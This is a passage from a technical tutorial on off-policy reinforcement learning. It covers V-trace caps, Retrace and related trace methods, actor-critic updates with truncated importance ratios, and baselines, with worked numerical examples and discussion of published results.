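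### IMPALA's sweep over ρ̄

There is less evidence about V-trace's own cap, ρ̄. Espeholt and colleagues tried values of 1, 10 and 100 while training on five DeepMind Lab tasks and found that 1 worked best. This is a good reason to start with 1, and it shows that a more biased critic can produce a better agent.

IMPALA's sweep over ρ̄ doesn't show that 1 is the best cap in general. It skips everything between 1 and 10, where most of the change happens in the running example. When the policy lag is small, few ratios exceed 10, so the sweep probably compared truncating at 1 with hardly truncating at all. IMPALA also multiplies its policy updates by the same truncated ratio, so a higher ρ̄ makes those updates noisier too, and the sweep can't separate this effect from the effect on the critic.

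Another comparison in the same paper better isolates the effect of correcting the critic. One variant trained its critic on uncorrected returns and used truncated ratios only in the policy updates. Without a replay buffer, V-trace scored higher than this variant on three of the five tasks, mostly by small margins. When half of each batch came from a replay buffer, V-trace scored higher on four. On a task about finding goals in a maze, V-trace scored 229 against 216 without replay and 251 against 205 with it. On a water-maze task, however, the variant with the uncorrected critic stayed ahead, 55 to 47. Correcting the critic mattered more with older data, as the theory predicts, but not on every task.

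*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) tested a cap in the range that IMPALA left untested. It used a V-trace-like target for simulated robots, with c̄ = 1 and ten runs per setting. A cap of ρ̄ = 1.5 scored higher than 1 in three of five configurations and lower in two. The largest difference was 4,749 against 3,449 on HalfCheetah, a running task, with standard errors of 419 and 550. The results give no strong reason to prefer either cap.

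Lowering ρ̄ reduces variance partly by shrinking the updates, which a smaller step size would also do. In the running example, with one-step targets and a step size of 0.01, the estimate eventually fluctuates around its fixed point with a standard deviation of about 0.09, whether ρ̄ is 1 or 4. The targets have lower variance at ρ̄ = 1, but the pull back towards the fixed point is weaker by almost the same proportion. The learner with ρ̄ = 4 converges 2.5 times as fast and has no bias.

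Rare actions change this comparison. If μ takes R only 1 percent of the time, the ratio for R is 80. The standard deviation rises to 0.36 without truncation, compared with 0.05 when ρ̄ = 1. But truncation now moves the fixed point from 8 to 0.48. With a small table of values, it is therefore usually better to wait for more data than to truncate. The case for a low cap is stronger in a large network, where one update with a weight of 80 can disturb the estimates for many other states.

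### Leaky V-trace

A hard cap treats a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 200 alike. Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) soften it in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, which describes an agent based on IMPALA that adjusts many of its own settings. Their leaky V-trace mixes the truncated ratio with the full one. If ℓ is the share of the full ratio, the TD-error weight is

ρ = (1 − ℓ) min(ρ̄, w) + ℓw,

and the trace weight has the same form with its own share. The paper's own parameter is 1 − ℓ. The agent adjusts it by gradient descent, measuring how a small change in the setting would have affected a later loss.

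The usual test identifies the fixed point. It is the value of the policy proportional to

(1 − ℓ) min(ρ̄μ, π) + ℓπ,

so the leak moves the answer from V-trace's intermediate policy towards π. In the running example with ρ̄ = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the weight for R is 2.5 and the fixed point is 7.14 instead of 5.

However, the weights no longer have an upper limit. With the same settings, a ratio of 200 produces a weight of 100.5. Unbounded weights are riskier in the traces, where they multiply across steps, than in ρ. If half of the full ratio leaks into the trace weight with c̄ = 1, the discounted second moment of the traces in the running example grows by 5 percent per step instead of shrinking. The leak in the traces should also be no larger than the leak in ρ, because otherwise a trace weight could exceed the corresponding TD-error weight, and the convergence proof for V-trace would no longer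 apply.

### Traces that take the past into account

History-dependent traces keep the fixed point at Q^π and try to get a better exchange between speed and variance. Daley and colleagues propose a rule that lets a trace recover after a cut, up to a ceiling that falls over time. In Recency-Bounded Importance Sampling (RBIS), the whole trace after t steps is

β_t = min(λ^t, β_{t−1} w_t), with β_0 = 1.

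With λ = 0.9, RBIS gives the sequence L, R the traces β_1 = 0.25 and β_2 = min(0.81, 0.25 × 4) = 0.81. Retrace's weight after the same two actions is 0.2025. An RBIS trace is never smaller than Retrace's and never larger than λ^t, and it meets a condition for convergence to Q^π.

Daley and colleagues tested RBIS in a 25-cell grid where one choice decides whether the agent takes the short or the long route to the goal. For each method and λ, they used the best step size and averaged 1,000 runs. RBIS had the highest peak performance, ahead of Retrace, the recursive variant of Retrace, and a method that caps the whole product of ratios. Three other grids gave similar results. Every method learned fastest with λ below 1, and the method that caps the whole product failed badly as λ approached 1, which fits its known risk of divergence.

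The outcome in the grid depends on a single important decision, and long traces help most in tasks like this. Retrace also lost less performance than the other methods at large λ, probably because its shorter traces reduced noise. RBIS is therefore worth trying when rewards are distant and a few actions decide the outcome, but λ needs tuning.

### Choosing the data or the cut-off point

The methods so far accept whatever data μ provides. Goodall and colleagues instead choose μ to make the estimates less noisy. They train a separate behaviour policy to approximate

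μ(a|x) ∝ π(a|x) √(E_π[G² | x, a]),

where G is the return. This policy takes an action more often than π does if the action tends to lead to large returns, positive or negative. The mean squared return obeys a Bellman equation of its own, with reward 2rQ^π − r² and discount γ², so an ordinary critic can learn it.

For plain importance-weighted returns, the effect can be large. In the running example, returns collected with π itself have a variance of 0.84. The formula raises the probability of taking R from 80 to 82 percent, which reduces the variance almost to zero. The weights are slightly larger for actions with low returns and slightly smaller for actions with high returns, so every weighted return is close to 8.

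Goodall and colleagues also state a theorem that the same policy reduces the variance of an untruncated V-trace-like target with exact values. The running example contradicts this, as the variance rises from 0.84 to 0.92. Such a target already contains the state's value, so its noise depends on how far each action's return is from that value. L's return is further from that value than R's, so a policy designed for this target would take L more often, not less. The method still improved on PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, in almost all experimental configurations, but the theorem is not a sound explanation for these gains. On a walking task, the method scored between 2,782 and 3,044, depending on the truncation, compared with 2,091 for PPO.

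*MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data and cuts each trace at a random point. After every action, the trace continues with probability 1 − min(1, π/μ) and otherwise ends. This is the reverse of Retrace. In the running example, MINT always stops after an R, which π favours, and continues three quarters of the time after an L. If π and μ are the same, it uses only one-step targets.

The idea is to imagine two trajectories, one from each policy, and follow the trace until they meet. Weights of 0 or 1 can't grow, and the fixed point is still Q^π, but convergence depends on how much the policies differ. Han and colleagues prove that the idealized version converges with no limit on trace length when the mismatch, half the summed absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities, is at most (1 − γ)/2. With a discount of 0.9, that limit is 0.05, and the mismatch in the running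 example is 0.6. In the two-state version, where L stays and R moves, the practical rule multiplies the error by −2.35 per expected update when λ = 1 and the trace has no maximum length, so it diverges. The factor for Q^π(λ) is the same. With λ = 0.7 and at most five steps, the settings in the paper's main robot experiments, the practical rule's factor is still −1.46.

MINT nevertheless did well in several benchmarks. On eleven simulated control tasks, its interquartile mean score, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of runs, was 0.457, compared with 0.366 for one-step soft actor-critic and 0.284 for the ten-step version. On Atari with limited data, it had a higher mean than its baseline but a lower median (0.152 against 0.313). In tests of evaluation alone, with a fixed critic, MINT was more accurate than Retrace on all four datasets when the policies differed moderately, but Retrace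 was more accurate when they differed a lot. One-step targets were the most accurate in most of these tests. MINT therefore looks reasonable for data from recent policies but risky for old data.

### A procedure for choosing

A good starting point for V-trace is to set both caps to 1 and record the average TD-error weight and how much the estimated return varies between actions in the same state. If the average weight stays above about 0.99, or if single actions hardly affect the return, the bias is likely to be small and the caps can stay at 1. The discount matters too, because small errors at each step add up over a longer horizon as γ approaches 1.

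More bias is acceptable when the learner has little data or will soon move on to another policy. The chain experiment supports this for early training and suggests reducing the bias later, for example by raising α in α-Retrace. Uncorrected returns are a reasonable choice when the data are only slightly old, but a poor one when the replay buffer is full of data from old policies or the values are used for more than ranking actions.

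If the bias is too large, it is better to raise ρ̄ first and leave c̄ at 1. The noise then grows roughly in proportion to ρ̄, as it did in the table of three-step targets, whereas a higher c̄ can make the noise compound. Values such as 1.5, 2 and 4 are worth trying before 10, and a smaller step size for the critic is worth trying before concluding that a higher cap is too noisy. The search can stop when the estimated values no longer change or when ρ̄ exceeds nearly all the ratios in the data. If the policy updates use the same ratio, a separate cap for them prevents a change meant for the critic from making them noisier too.

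Learning Q with Retrace is a good choice when the behaviour and target policies differ persistently and the values themselves must be accurate. It requires either a manageable number of actions or a way to sample fresh actions from π. If Retrace's traces are too short, RBIS is worth trying before α-Retrace or C-trace because it keeps the fixed point at Q^π. When a few very large ratios cause most of the trouble, it may be easier to collect fresher data or to make the behaviour policy take the neglected actions more often.

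## Using the target to improve the policy

An actor-critic learner uses its value estimates (the critic) to change its policy (the actor). V-trace's targets train both, so a bias in the critic can change which actions the policy makes more likely.

### The actor update

With on-policy data, the standard policy-gradient update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇log π(a|x) × (Q(x, a) − V(x)).

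The first factor, the score, is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the recorded action. The second is the action's advantage, so an action with a higher value than the state's average becomes more likely. The value subtracted from Q is called the baseline.

Espeholt and colleagues give the V-trace version:

ρ_t ∇log π(a_t|x_t) × (r_t + γv_{t+1} − V(x_t)).

IMPALA multiplies the score by the truncated ratio ρ_t and estimates Q from the reward and the V-trace target of the next state. It also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness so that the policy doesn't settle on one action too early.

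In the earlier hand calculation, μ took R, L, R, V was 4 everywhere and both caps were 1. The targets for the second and third states were 4.035 and 4.6. The advantage estimates are therefore

1 + 0.9 × 4.035 − 4 = 0.6315 for the first R,

0 + 0.9 × 4.6 − 4 = 0.14 for the L, and

1 + 0.9 × 4 − 4 = 0.6 for the last R.

The L gets a positive estimate only because an R happened to follow it. With the weights 1, 0.25 and 1, the three scores are multiplied by 0.6315, 0.035 and 0.6.

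The ratio in the actor update seems to matter more than correcting the critic. In IMPALA's experiments, correcting only the actor gave higher scores than no correction on all five DeepMind Lab tasks, with and without a replay buffer. Without replay, the score for finding goals in a maze rose from 95 to 216, and the score for a laser-tag game rose from 5 to 25. A simpler remedy, adding a tiny constant to keep log π from becoming extreme, gave scores of only 108 and 4.

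A likely reason is that the ratio shrinks toward zero as π becomes less likely to take an action. Without the ratio, old data that contain a bad action many times keep pushing its probability down, however small it already is.

### Why the estimate uses the next state's target

It may seem simpler to use v_t − V(x_t) as the advantage, since v_t is the target for the current state. But v_t already contains a weight for the current action. If V equals V^{π_ρ̄}, the value of V-trace's intermediate policy, Espeholt and colleagues show that the average of v_t after action a is

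(1 − ρ)V(x) + ρQ(x, a),

where ρ is that action's truncated ratio and Q is the action value under π_ρ̄. The average of r_t + γv_{t+1} is Q(x, a) itself.

In the running example with ρ̄ = 1, V is 5 and the action values under π_ρ̄ are 4.5 for L and 5.5 for R. The advantages are therefore −0.5 and 0.5, but v_t − V averages −0.125 after an L because it already includes the factor ρ = 1/4. The actor update multiplies by ρ again, so an L gets a sixteenth of its on-policy weight instead of a quarter. With ρ̄ = 4, the TD error of an R would be multiplied by 16.

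If the trace weight equals the TD-error weight, as it does when both caps are 1, the relation holds for every sample:

v_t − V(x_t) = ρ_t (r_t + γv_{t+1} − V(x_t)).

A program can therefore use v_t − V(x_t) in this case if it leaves out the extra ρ_t. The pseudocode of Schmitt and colleagues multiplies v_t − V(x_t) by the extra ρ_t, although their main text uses the next state's target. On-policy tests can't reveal this mistake because every ratio is 1.

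Espeholt and colleagues also tested r_t + γV(x_{t+1}), which is equally correct on average when the critic is exact. It did worse than r_t + γv_{t+1}, both in the three best runs and across all hyperparameter settings. It doesn't use the later rewards in the trajectory, so it depends more on the critic's accuracy.

### Whose gradient the actor follows

Averaging the actor update over μ's actions gives

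Σ_a min(ρ̄μ(a|x), π(a|x)) × A(x, a) × ∇log π(a|x),

where A is the advantage under π_ρ̄. The minima are π_ρ̄'s probabilities times their sum Z, so this is Z times an average over the actions of π_ρ̄. Both the weights and the advantages belong to π_ρ̄, and the learner is approximately climbing the gradient of that policy's value.

The practical update only approximates the exact gradient of π_ρ̄'s value because the cap affects some actions. If π's probability for such an action rises slightly, min(ρ̄μ, π) stays at ρ̄μ, so the exact gradient has no term for that action. Espeholt and colleagues derive their update with ∇log π_ρ̄, which also has no such term, but their algorithm uses ∇log π. In the running example, the exact gradient with respect to R's logit (the number that a softmax policy turns into a probability) is 0.2 if later values are held fixed. The practical update, divided by Z,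 gives 0.25, so both make R more likely.

Whether following this gradient also improves π depends largely on whether the action values of the two policies rank actions alike.

The policy update depends on which states are in the data as well as which actions. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) lists three things that off-policy methods are meant to recover from old data: averages over π, the distribution of states that π visits, and π's action values. V-trace's actor partly corrects the averages, leaves the state distribution as μ produced it, and uses π_ρ̄'s action values in place of π's.

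Even with exact values, the usual update differs from the true gradient at a single state because it ignores how the new policy will act later. Tang and colleagues prove that the error is at most η times the size of the largest true gradient, where η is the contraction rate of a V-trace operator with untruncated ρ. In the running example, raising π's probability of R increases V^π at a rate of 10, but the one-step update accounts for only 1. Their multi-step actor update, DoMo-AC, carries the gradient along the trace, giving 1.56 when c̄ is 1 and the full 10 without truncation. With a single state, this changes only the size of the update, but with several states it can change the direction. DoMo-AC improved on an IMPALA baseline on 57 Atari games.

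### A choice that comes out wrong

A two-step problem without discounting shows how the critic's bias can reverse a decision. In the first state, option A gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. Option B leads to a second state, where L gives a reward of 0, R gives a reward of 1, and either action ends the episode. Both policies choose A and B with equal probability in the first state. In the second, as in the running example, μ takes R with probability 0.2 and π takes it with probability 0.8.

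Under π, option B is worth 0.8 and option A is worth 0.6. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace evaluates a policy that takes R half the time, so its estimate for B is 0.5. The first state's value is then 0.55, and the advantages are +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. Under π they would be −0.1 and +0.1. The actor therefore moves towards A. No ratio in the first state is truncated, so all of the error comes from the critic.

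The estimate for B depends on the data and the cap:

| μ in the second state | ρ̄ | Estimated value of B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.50 | A |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.5 | 0.60 | neither |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 2 | 0.67 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.71 | B |

Data from the even policy correct the ranking under the same cap, because μ then takes R often enough to raise R's minimum from 0.2 to 0.5. Any μ that takes R more than 30 percent of the time would also correct it. A critic trained with Retrace would value B at 0.8 regardless of the data.

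The learner can recover from this mistake because it also improves its policy in the second state. Once π takes R more than 87 percent of the time, the estimate for B exceeds 0.6, even with the original data. But if the data are fixed and an entropy bonus keeps the probability of R at 80 percent, the learner will always prefer A. If the learner instead gathers new data with its own policy, visits to the second state will correct the estimate, but it makes fewer of these visits as its preference for A grows.

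### The distortion factor

Truncation can also mislead the actor when the critic is perfect. Schmitt and colleagues analyse the update without a baseline, which they leave out for simplicity. Its average over μ is then equal to

Σ_a π(a|x) × ω(x, a) Q(x, a) × ∇log π(a|x), with ω = min(1, ρ̄μ/π).

Without ω, this would be the correct update at that state. The actor is instead updated as if each action's value were ωQ, which shrinks the value of any action that π takes more than ρ̄ times as often as μ did.

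They use this to prove that a V-trace policy gradient from purely off-policy data can fail to find the best policy, even with the optimal value function. Their example has one decision with action values 2 and 5. The behaviour policy is (0.9, 0.1), the target policy starts at (0.5, 0.5), and ρ̄ is 1. The distortion factors are 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the distorted values are 2 and 1. They conclude that the learner ends up always taking the first action, which is worse.

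That last step keeps ω at its starting value. But as π moves away from the second action, the ratio μ/π for that action rises, and so does its distorted value. The two distorted values are equal when 5 × 0.1/π(2) = 2, which gives π(2) = 0.25, so the policy settles at (0.75, 0.25). The proposition still holds, because this policy is far from the best one. It is worth 2.75, less than the starting policy's 3.5.

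The result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If both action values were 95 higher, the second action would still be better, but the policy would settle at about (0.897, 0.103), almost exactly μ. If both were 3 lower, at −1 and 2, the learner would correctly move to the second action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that truncated weights generally have this defect. With full ratios, adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged because the weighted scores average zero, but truncation makes that average nonzero.

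### What a baseline changes

For the same reason, subtracting a baseline changes the direction of the average update when the ratios are truncated. With full ratios, it affects only the noise. V-trace's own baseline happens to remove the failure in the proof.

Take a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action. Raising the logit of action b changes log π(a) at a rate of 1 − π(b) if a is b, and −π(b) otherwise. Write m(a) for min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a)) and A(a) for the action value minus the baseline. The average change in the logit of b is then proportional to

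m(b)A(b) − π(b) Σ_a m(a)A(a).

If the baseline is V^{π_ρ̄}, the sum is zero, because the minima are proportional to π_ρ̄'s probabilities and advantages over a policy average to zero under that policy. This leaves only m(b)A(b), so each logit moves in the direction given by the sign of its action's advantage over π_ρ̄. The best action's logit never falls, because that action's value is at least the average under π_ρ̄.

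In Schmitt and colleagues' example, the minima are 0.5 and 0.1, so the baseline is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = 2.5. The advantages are −0.5 and 2.5, and the logits change by −0.25 and +0.25. The learner keeps moving towards the second action until it nearly always takes it.

A converged V-trace critic supplies this baseline, so the canonical algorithm avoids this counterexample. The problem can still occur early in training. At the starting policy, any constant baseline above 1.25 gives the right direction, but a critic that starts at zero is too low. In the two-step choice, however, the action values themselves are wrong, and subtracting the right baseline can't restore their order.

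With more than two actions, the best action can also lose ground for a while. Suppose the action values are 0, 0.8 and 1, with

μ = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and π = (0.1, 0.45, 0.45).

With ρ̄ = 1, the baseline V^{π_ρ̄} is 0.683. The table compares the average change in each logit with the change that on-policy data would produce.

| Action value | On-policy | V-trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.081 | −0.068 |
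| 0.8 | −0.005 | +0.053 |
| 1 | +0.086 | +0.016 |

The middle action's value, 0.8, is below π's average of 0.81 but above π_ρ̄'s average, so V-trace raises its logit. That logit rises faster than the best action's, and the best action's probability falls. This changes once the worst action's probability is close to zero, because π_ρ̄'s average then exceeds 0.8 and the middle action's logit starts to fall.

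The factor m(b) also makes the actor slow to raise the probability of an action that μ seldom took. *GIPO* (2026) describes the same weakness in other conservative policy updates, which may learn little from old replay data.

### Baselines for language models

Many language-model trainers have no critic and subtract the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) splits the average update at each token into a signal, which is the covariance between reward and score, and what it calls drift, which is the mean reward times the mean score. Drift carries no information about which token was better. When rewards are positive, it pulls the trained model towards the model that generated the text, just as adding 95 to both action values pulled π towards μ. Full importance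 ratios remove drift, but clipping the ratios brings it back.

Han and Hu show that a group mean fully solves this if the learner applies one truncated ratio to the whole response, but not if it applies a separate ratio to each token. A half-finished response may already be likely to succeed or fail, and a critic's V(x) can reflect that, while a single baseline for the prompt can't.

Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the mean weighted score at each token, a method they call score centering. The learner can calculate this mean because the vocabulary is finite, and using only the generating model's 128 most likely tokens approximates it well. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles and updated the generating model only every 64 steps, a deliberately severe delay meant to make differences between methods visible in short runs. Combining centering with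 truncated or masked ratios worked better than centering or the ratios alone.

For fixed action values, score centering has the same average effect as a baseline equal to the mean of Q under μ. With either this baseline or V^{π_ρ̄}, adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the update, but the two baselines give different updates. In the three-action example, centering changes the logits by −0.057, +0.102 and −0.044, so it lowers the best action's logit. A critic trained with V-trace is the safer baseline in this example, if it is accurate.

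### Fresh data in every batch

The first remedy in Schmitt and colleagues is to include some on-policy data in every batch. If a share α is on-policy, the actor behaves as if the action value were

α d^π Q + (1 − α) d^μ ωQ,

where d^π and d^μ measure how often each policy visits the state. For the best action a* to stay ahead of every other action b, α must satisfy

α/(1 − α) > (ωQ(b) − ωQ(a*)) / (Q(a*) − Q(b)) × d^μ/d^π,

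where ωQ(b) is the distorted value of b. The required share is small if the best action is far ahead or if π visits the state often.

In the paper's two-action example, with equal visits, the right-hand side is (2 − 1)/(5 − 2) at the start, so α must exceed one quarter. The distortion grows as π moves towards the second action, which is the better one, so α must exceed one third for π to choose it every time. With α at one eighth, the policy settles at choosing the better action about 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for replay alone. These figures apply to the update without a baseline. With V^{π_ρ̄} as the baseline, this example needs no on-policy data.

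Fresh data also help the critic. In the two-step choice, the estimate for B exceeds 0.6 once more than a sixth of the data in the second state come from π. With one eighth, the estimate is only 0.58. What matters is the share in that state, not in the whole batch, and this share shrinks if the learner chooses B less often.

The experiments, published in 2019, trained a single agent on all 30 DeepMind Lab tasks in DMLab-30. Training was stable when half, a quarter or an eighth of each batch was fresh data and the rest came from a replay buffer of 10 million observations. The agent learned most from a given amount of experience when an eighth was fresh. When the whole batch came from replay, performance dropped sharply. These results support mixing fresh and replayed data in practice, but they don't show that the distortion factor caused the drop. Removing fresh data also makes the critic more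 biased and leaves the agent learning from states that its current policy may seldom visit.

A softer version samples recent data more often. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, point out that uniform sampling from a growing buffer favours old experience over the course of training, because it has had more chances to be drawn. They show that weighting samples by 1/age lowers both bias and variance in their error bound. Their analysis covers critics for Q and does not require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

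### Leaving out distant data

Schmitt and colleagues' other remedy is a trust region. Usually this term means a limit on how far one update may move the policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains why closeness helps: clipped ratios give a biased gradient, but classical theory still guarantees improvement if the target and behaviour policies are close enough. Schmitt and colleagues apply the limit to the data. They discard a transition if

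KL(π || π_ρ̄) = Σ_a π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π_ρ̄(a|x))

reaches a chosen threshold. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policies are equal and grows as they separate. A multi-step target stops at the first state that fails the test, and the learner uses discarded transitions for neither the actor nor the critic.

In the second state of the two-step choice, the divergence is 0.193 for data from μ = (0.8, 0.2) and 0.019 for data from (0.5, 0.5). A threshold of 0.1 would discard the first and keep the second. If the buffer held equal amounts of both, this would raise the estimate for B from 0.64 to 0.71.

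Their pseudocode tests KL(π || μ) instead, which gives 0.832 and 0.193, so the same threshold would discard everything. KL(π || π_ρ̄) is the better test because V-trace evaluates π_ρ̄. If π is deterministic, for example, V-trace has no bias and KL(π || π_ρ̄) is zero, but KL(π || μ) can be very large.

The test must depend on the state, not on the recorded action. If a learner in the running example discarded every action with a ratio below 0.5, only Rs would remain, and the critic would converge to 10, the value of always taking R. With a test based on the state, the learner keeps or drops all of a behaviour policy's actions in that state together, so the fixed point of untruncated importance sampling is still V^π, whichever behaviour policies remain. V-trace stays biased, but the learner avoids the behaviour policies that bias it most. Some language-model systems apply a cruder rule based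 on age. Kimi k1.5, which generates long responses in segments, can leave older segments out of its policy loss, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

The trust region matters most when several agents share a replay buffer, because their policies may differ greatly. In a DMLab-30 experiment, ten agents with different hyperparameters trained side by side. Sharing a buffer without the trust region was worse than using no replay. Adding the trust region fixed this, but raising ρ̄ to 2 or 4 did not. These results add some evidence about values of ρ̄ that IMPALA's sweep skipped, although Schmitt and colleagues did not repeat these runs three times, as they did for their other DMLab-30 experiments.

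The complete agent, LASER, combines replay with fresh data and uses the trust region when agents share experience. The table gives its median scores from 2019, on a scale where 100 percent is human performance. The earlier agents are the strongest IMPALA variants in the paper's comparison.

| Agent | DMLab-30 | Atari, 50 million frames | Atari, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier IMPALA agents | 85.5% | – | 288% |
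| LASER, separate replay | 95.4% | 233% | 431% |
| LASER, shared replay | 97.2% | 370% | 448% |

At the time, 448 percent was the best Atari result for agents trained on up to 200 million frames. The only earlier agent above 400 percent, R2D2, needed more than 3 billion frames. But the frame counts are per agent, and nine agents shared the Atari buffer, so each could learn from about nine times as much experience as it collected itself. Most of the LASER scores also come from the best agent in a group, while the 431 percent comes from a single agent with settings tuned in earlier work. Sharing gives a large gain at 50 million frames but only a small one at 200 million.

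## Learning while the policy, the data or the reward changes

A fixed point is defined for one target policy π, one behaviour policy μ and one reward function. During training, the learner keeps updating π, newer actors or a replay buffer keep changing μ, and the reward may change too. The importance ratio π/μ reflects changes in either policy but not in the reward, because it depends only on action probabilities.

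### A critic that follows a moving policy

V-trace's intermediate policy is proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π), so it shifts whenever π or μ does. Suppose π in the running example gradually learns to take R. The table gives V-trace's fixed point with ρ̄ = 1 when μ is an earlier version of π whose probability of taking R is 0.1 lower, and when μ takes R with probability 0.2 throughout.

| π's probability of R | V^π | Fixed point, μ trails by 0.1 | Fixed point, μ stays at 0.2 |
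|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.44 | 2.86 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7.78 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.89 | 6.67 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.89 | 9.52 |

The critic's estimate stays close to π's value when the data are recent. With fixed data, the gap grows to about 3 and then closes, because V-trace has no bias once π is deterministic, but by the last row the average weight is only 0.21 and learning is slow. Older data can bias the critic towards the older policy's value whether π has improved or become worse. For example, if π takes R half the time and μ took it 60 percent of the time, the fixed point is 5.56, which overestimates π's value. Retrace's fixed point doesn't depend on the data.

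The critic also lags behind the fixed point as it moves. Suppose π's probability of R rises by 0.01 per update and μ trails π by ten updates. V-trace's fixed point then rises by about 0.11 per update. With both caps at 1 and unending trajectories, each expected update closes 47 percent of the remaining distance, so the critic settles about 0.23 below the fixed point. If the learner moves only a tenth of the way to its target each time, the gap is about 2.3. This is four times the truncation error of 0.56 when π's probability of R is 0.5. A larger step size or a slower actor reduces the gap, but neither changes the fixed-point bias for a given π and μ.

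Keeping the value estimate closer to μ's value can be useful, because policy updates are noisy and the next one may undo the last. If μ takes R half the time and π wavers between 0.4 and 0.6, V^π swings between 4 and 6, while V-trace's fixed point only moves between 4.44 and 5.56. The critic therefore responds about half as strongly to changes that may not last. Clipping also prevents any sample of a rarely tried action from getting a weight above 1. The remaining bias does little harm if the actors soon copy the new policy, because the gap between the fixed point and V^π then closes.

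It is simply an error when the data don't catch up, as with a fixed dataset, a large buffer that the learner samples uniformly, or states that only old policies visited. It also does harm when one decision depends on a recent improvement in a later one, as in the earlier two-step choice.

### Retrace's control theorem

Espeholt and colleagues prove that V-trace converges when the target policy π and the behaviour policy μ are both fixed. Munos and colleagues prove a stronger result for Retrace, that Q converges to Q*, the action values of the best possible policy, even if the target policy changes after every update and the behaviour policies are arbitrary.

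The main condition is that the target policies are increasingly greedy. Each new policy must do at least as well as the previous one when the newest Q is the judge:

Σ_a π_{k+1}(a|x) Q_{k+1}(x, a) ≥ Σ_a π_k(a|x) Q_{k+1}(x, a).

Let ε_k measure how far π_k falls short of the greedy policy, relative to the size of Q_k. For expected updates, the theorem states that

‖Q_{k+1} − Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q_k − Q*‖ + ε_k‖Q_k‖,

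where ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs. If ε_k goes to zero, Q_k converges to Q*. The trace weights must lie between 0 and π/μ, as in the evaluation proof, and may depend only on the current state and action.

A further condition is that no expected TD error is negative at the start. A learner can ensure this by initializing every value to −R_max/(1 − γ), the lowest return possible when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max.

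The proof bounds the new values from above and below. The upper bound resembles the one in the evaluation proof. The average under π_k can't exceed the value of the best action, so the new Q can't exceed Q* by more than γ times the largest old error. The lower bound depends on the starting condition. If every expected TD error is zero or positive, the later terms in the trace can only raise the target above its one-step value, which is already close enough to Q* apart from the ε_k term. Increasingly greedy policies then keep the expected TD errors from turning negative after the update.

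In the running example, the best policy always takes R, so Q* is 9 for L and 10 for R. Suppose μ keeps taking R only 20 percent of the time, the target policy is greedy, and both estimates start at −10, with the first tie broken in favour of R. Each expected update multiplies the largest error by 0.878, so about 36 updates reduce it to a hundredth of its initial size. The estimates therefore approach the values of the best policy, even though all the data come from μ.

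Learning from samples needs further assumptions. Munos and colleagues require continued visits to every state-action pair, suitable step sizes, and trajectories whose squared length has a finite average. They drop the condition on the starting values but add a technical one about two operators. P averages Q over next states and π's actions, and P′ is the same operator with min(π, μ) in place of π. In the limit, applying P and then P′ must give the same result as applying them in the reverse order. This holds if μ gives the greedy action the same probability in every state, as an ε-greedy policy with a fixed ε does. The phrase "arbitrary behaviour policies" therefore describes the theorem about expected updates better than the one about samples.

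Even so, the behaviour policy never has to stop exploring, whereas earlier convergence results for multi-step control assumed that it would become greedy in the limit. As a corollary, Munos and colleagues proved that Watkins's Q(λ), a 1989 method that cuts its traces at the first non-greedy action, converges under the same conditions. They left open whether the technical condition is necessary and whether the result extends to traces that depend on the past, such as those in their own recursive variant.

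ε-greedy policies are increasingly greedy if ε never rises, but softmax policies whose temperature never rises don't always qualify. Munos and colleagues list both as examples, but their appendix proof for softmax computes the older policy from the newer Q. If R's estimated advantage over L shrinks from 2 to 1 while the temperature stays at 1, the softmax probability of R falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The new policy is then less greedy than the old one under the new Q, so the condition fails. The theorem is safer to rely on with ε-greedy targets, or after checking the inequality directly.

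### What is known for actor-critic learners

An actor trained by gradient steps has no guarantee of being increasingly greedy, and an entropy bonus stops it from ever becoming greedy. Retrace's theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual actor-critic. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* gives a guarantee for a learner with a truncated critic, though with a fixed behaviour policy. The critic uses Q-trace, which truncates the ratio inside the TD error as well, and the actor then updates

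π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x) exp(βQ_{t+1}(x, a)),

where β is the actor's step size. The loss compared with the best policy is at most a sum of four terms: the critic's unfinished convergence, its noise, the truncation bias and the actor's unfinished convergence. The actor's term shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. More data and smaller critic steps reduce the first two. The truncation term is

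4 max(0, 1 − ρ̄ μ_min) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives to any action.

This term vanishes only when ρ̄ is at least 1/μ_min, which is 5 in the running example. The largest ratio is now 4, but as π approaches always taking R, the ratio for R rises towards 1/0.2 = 5, and a cap below 5 that truncated nothing at the start would begin to truncate it. A cap chosen for a learner that is still improving therefore has to allow for its later policies.

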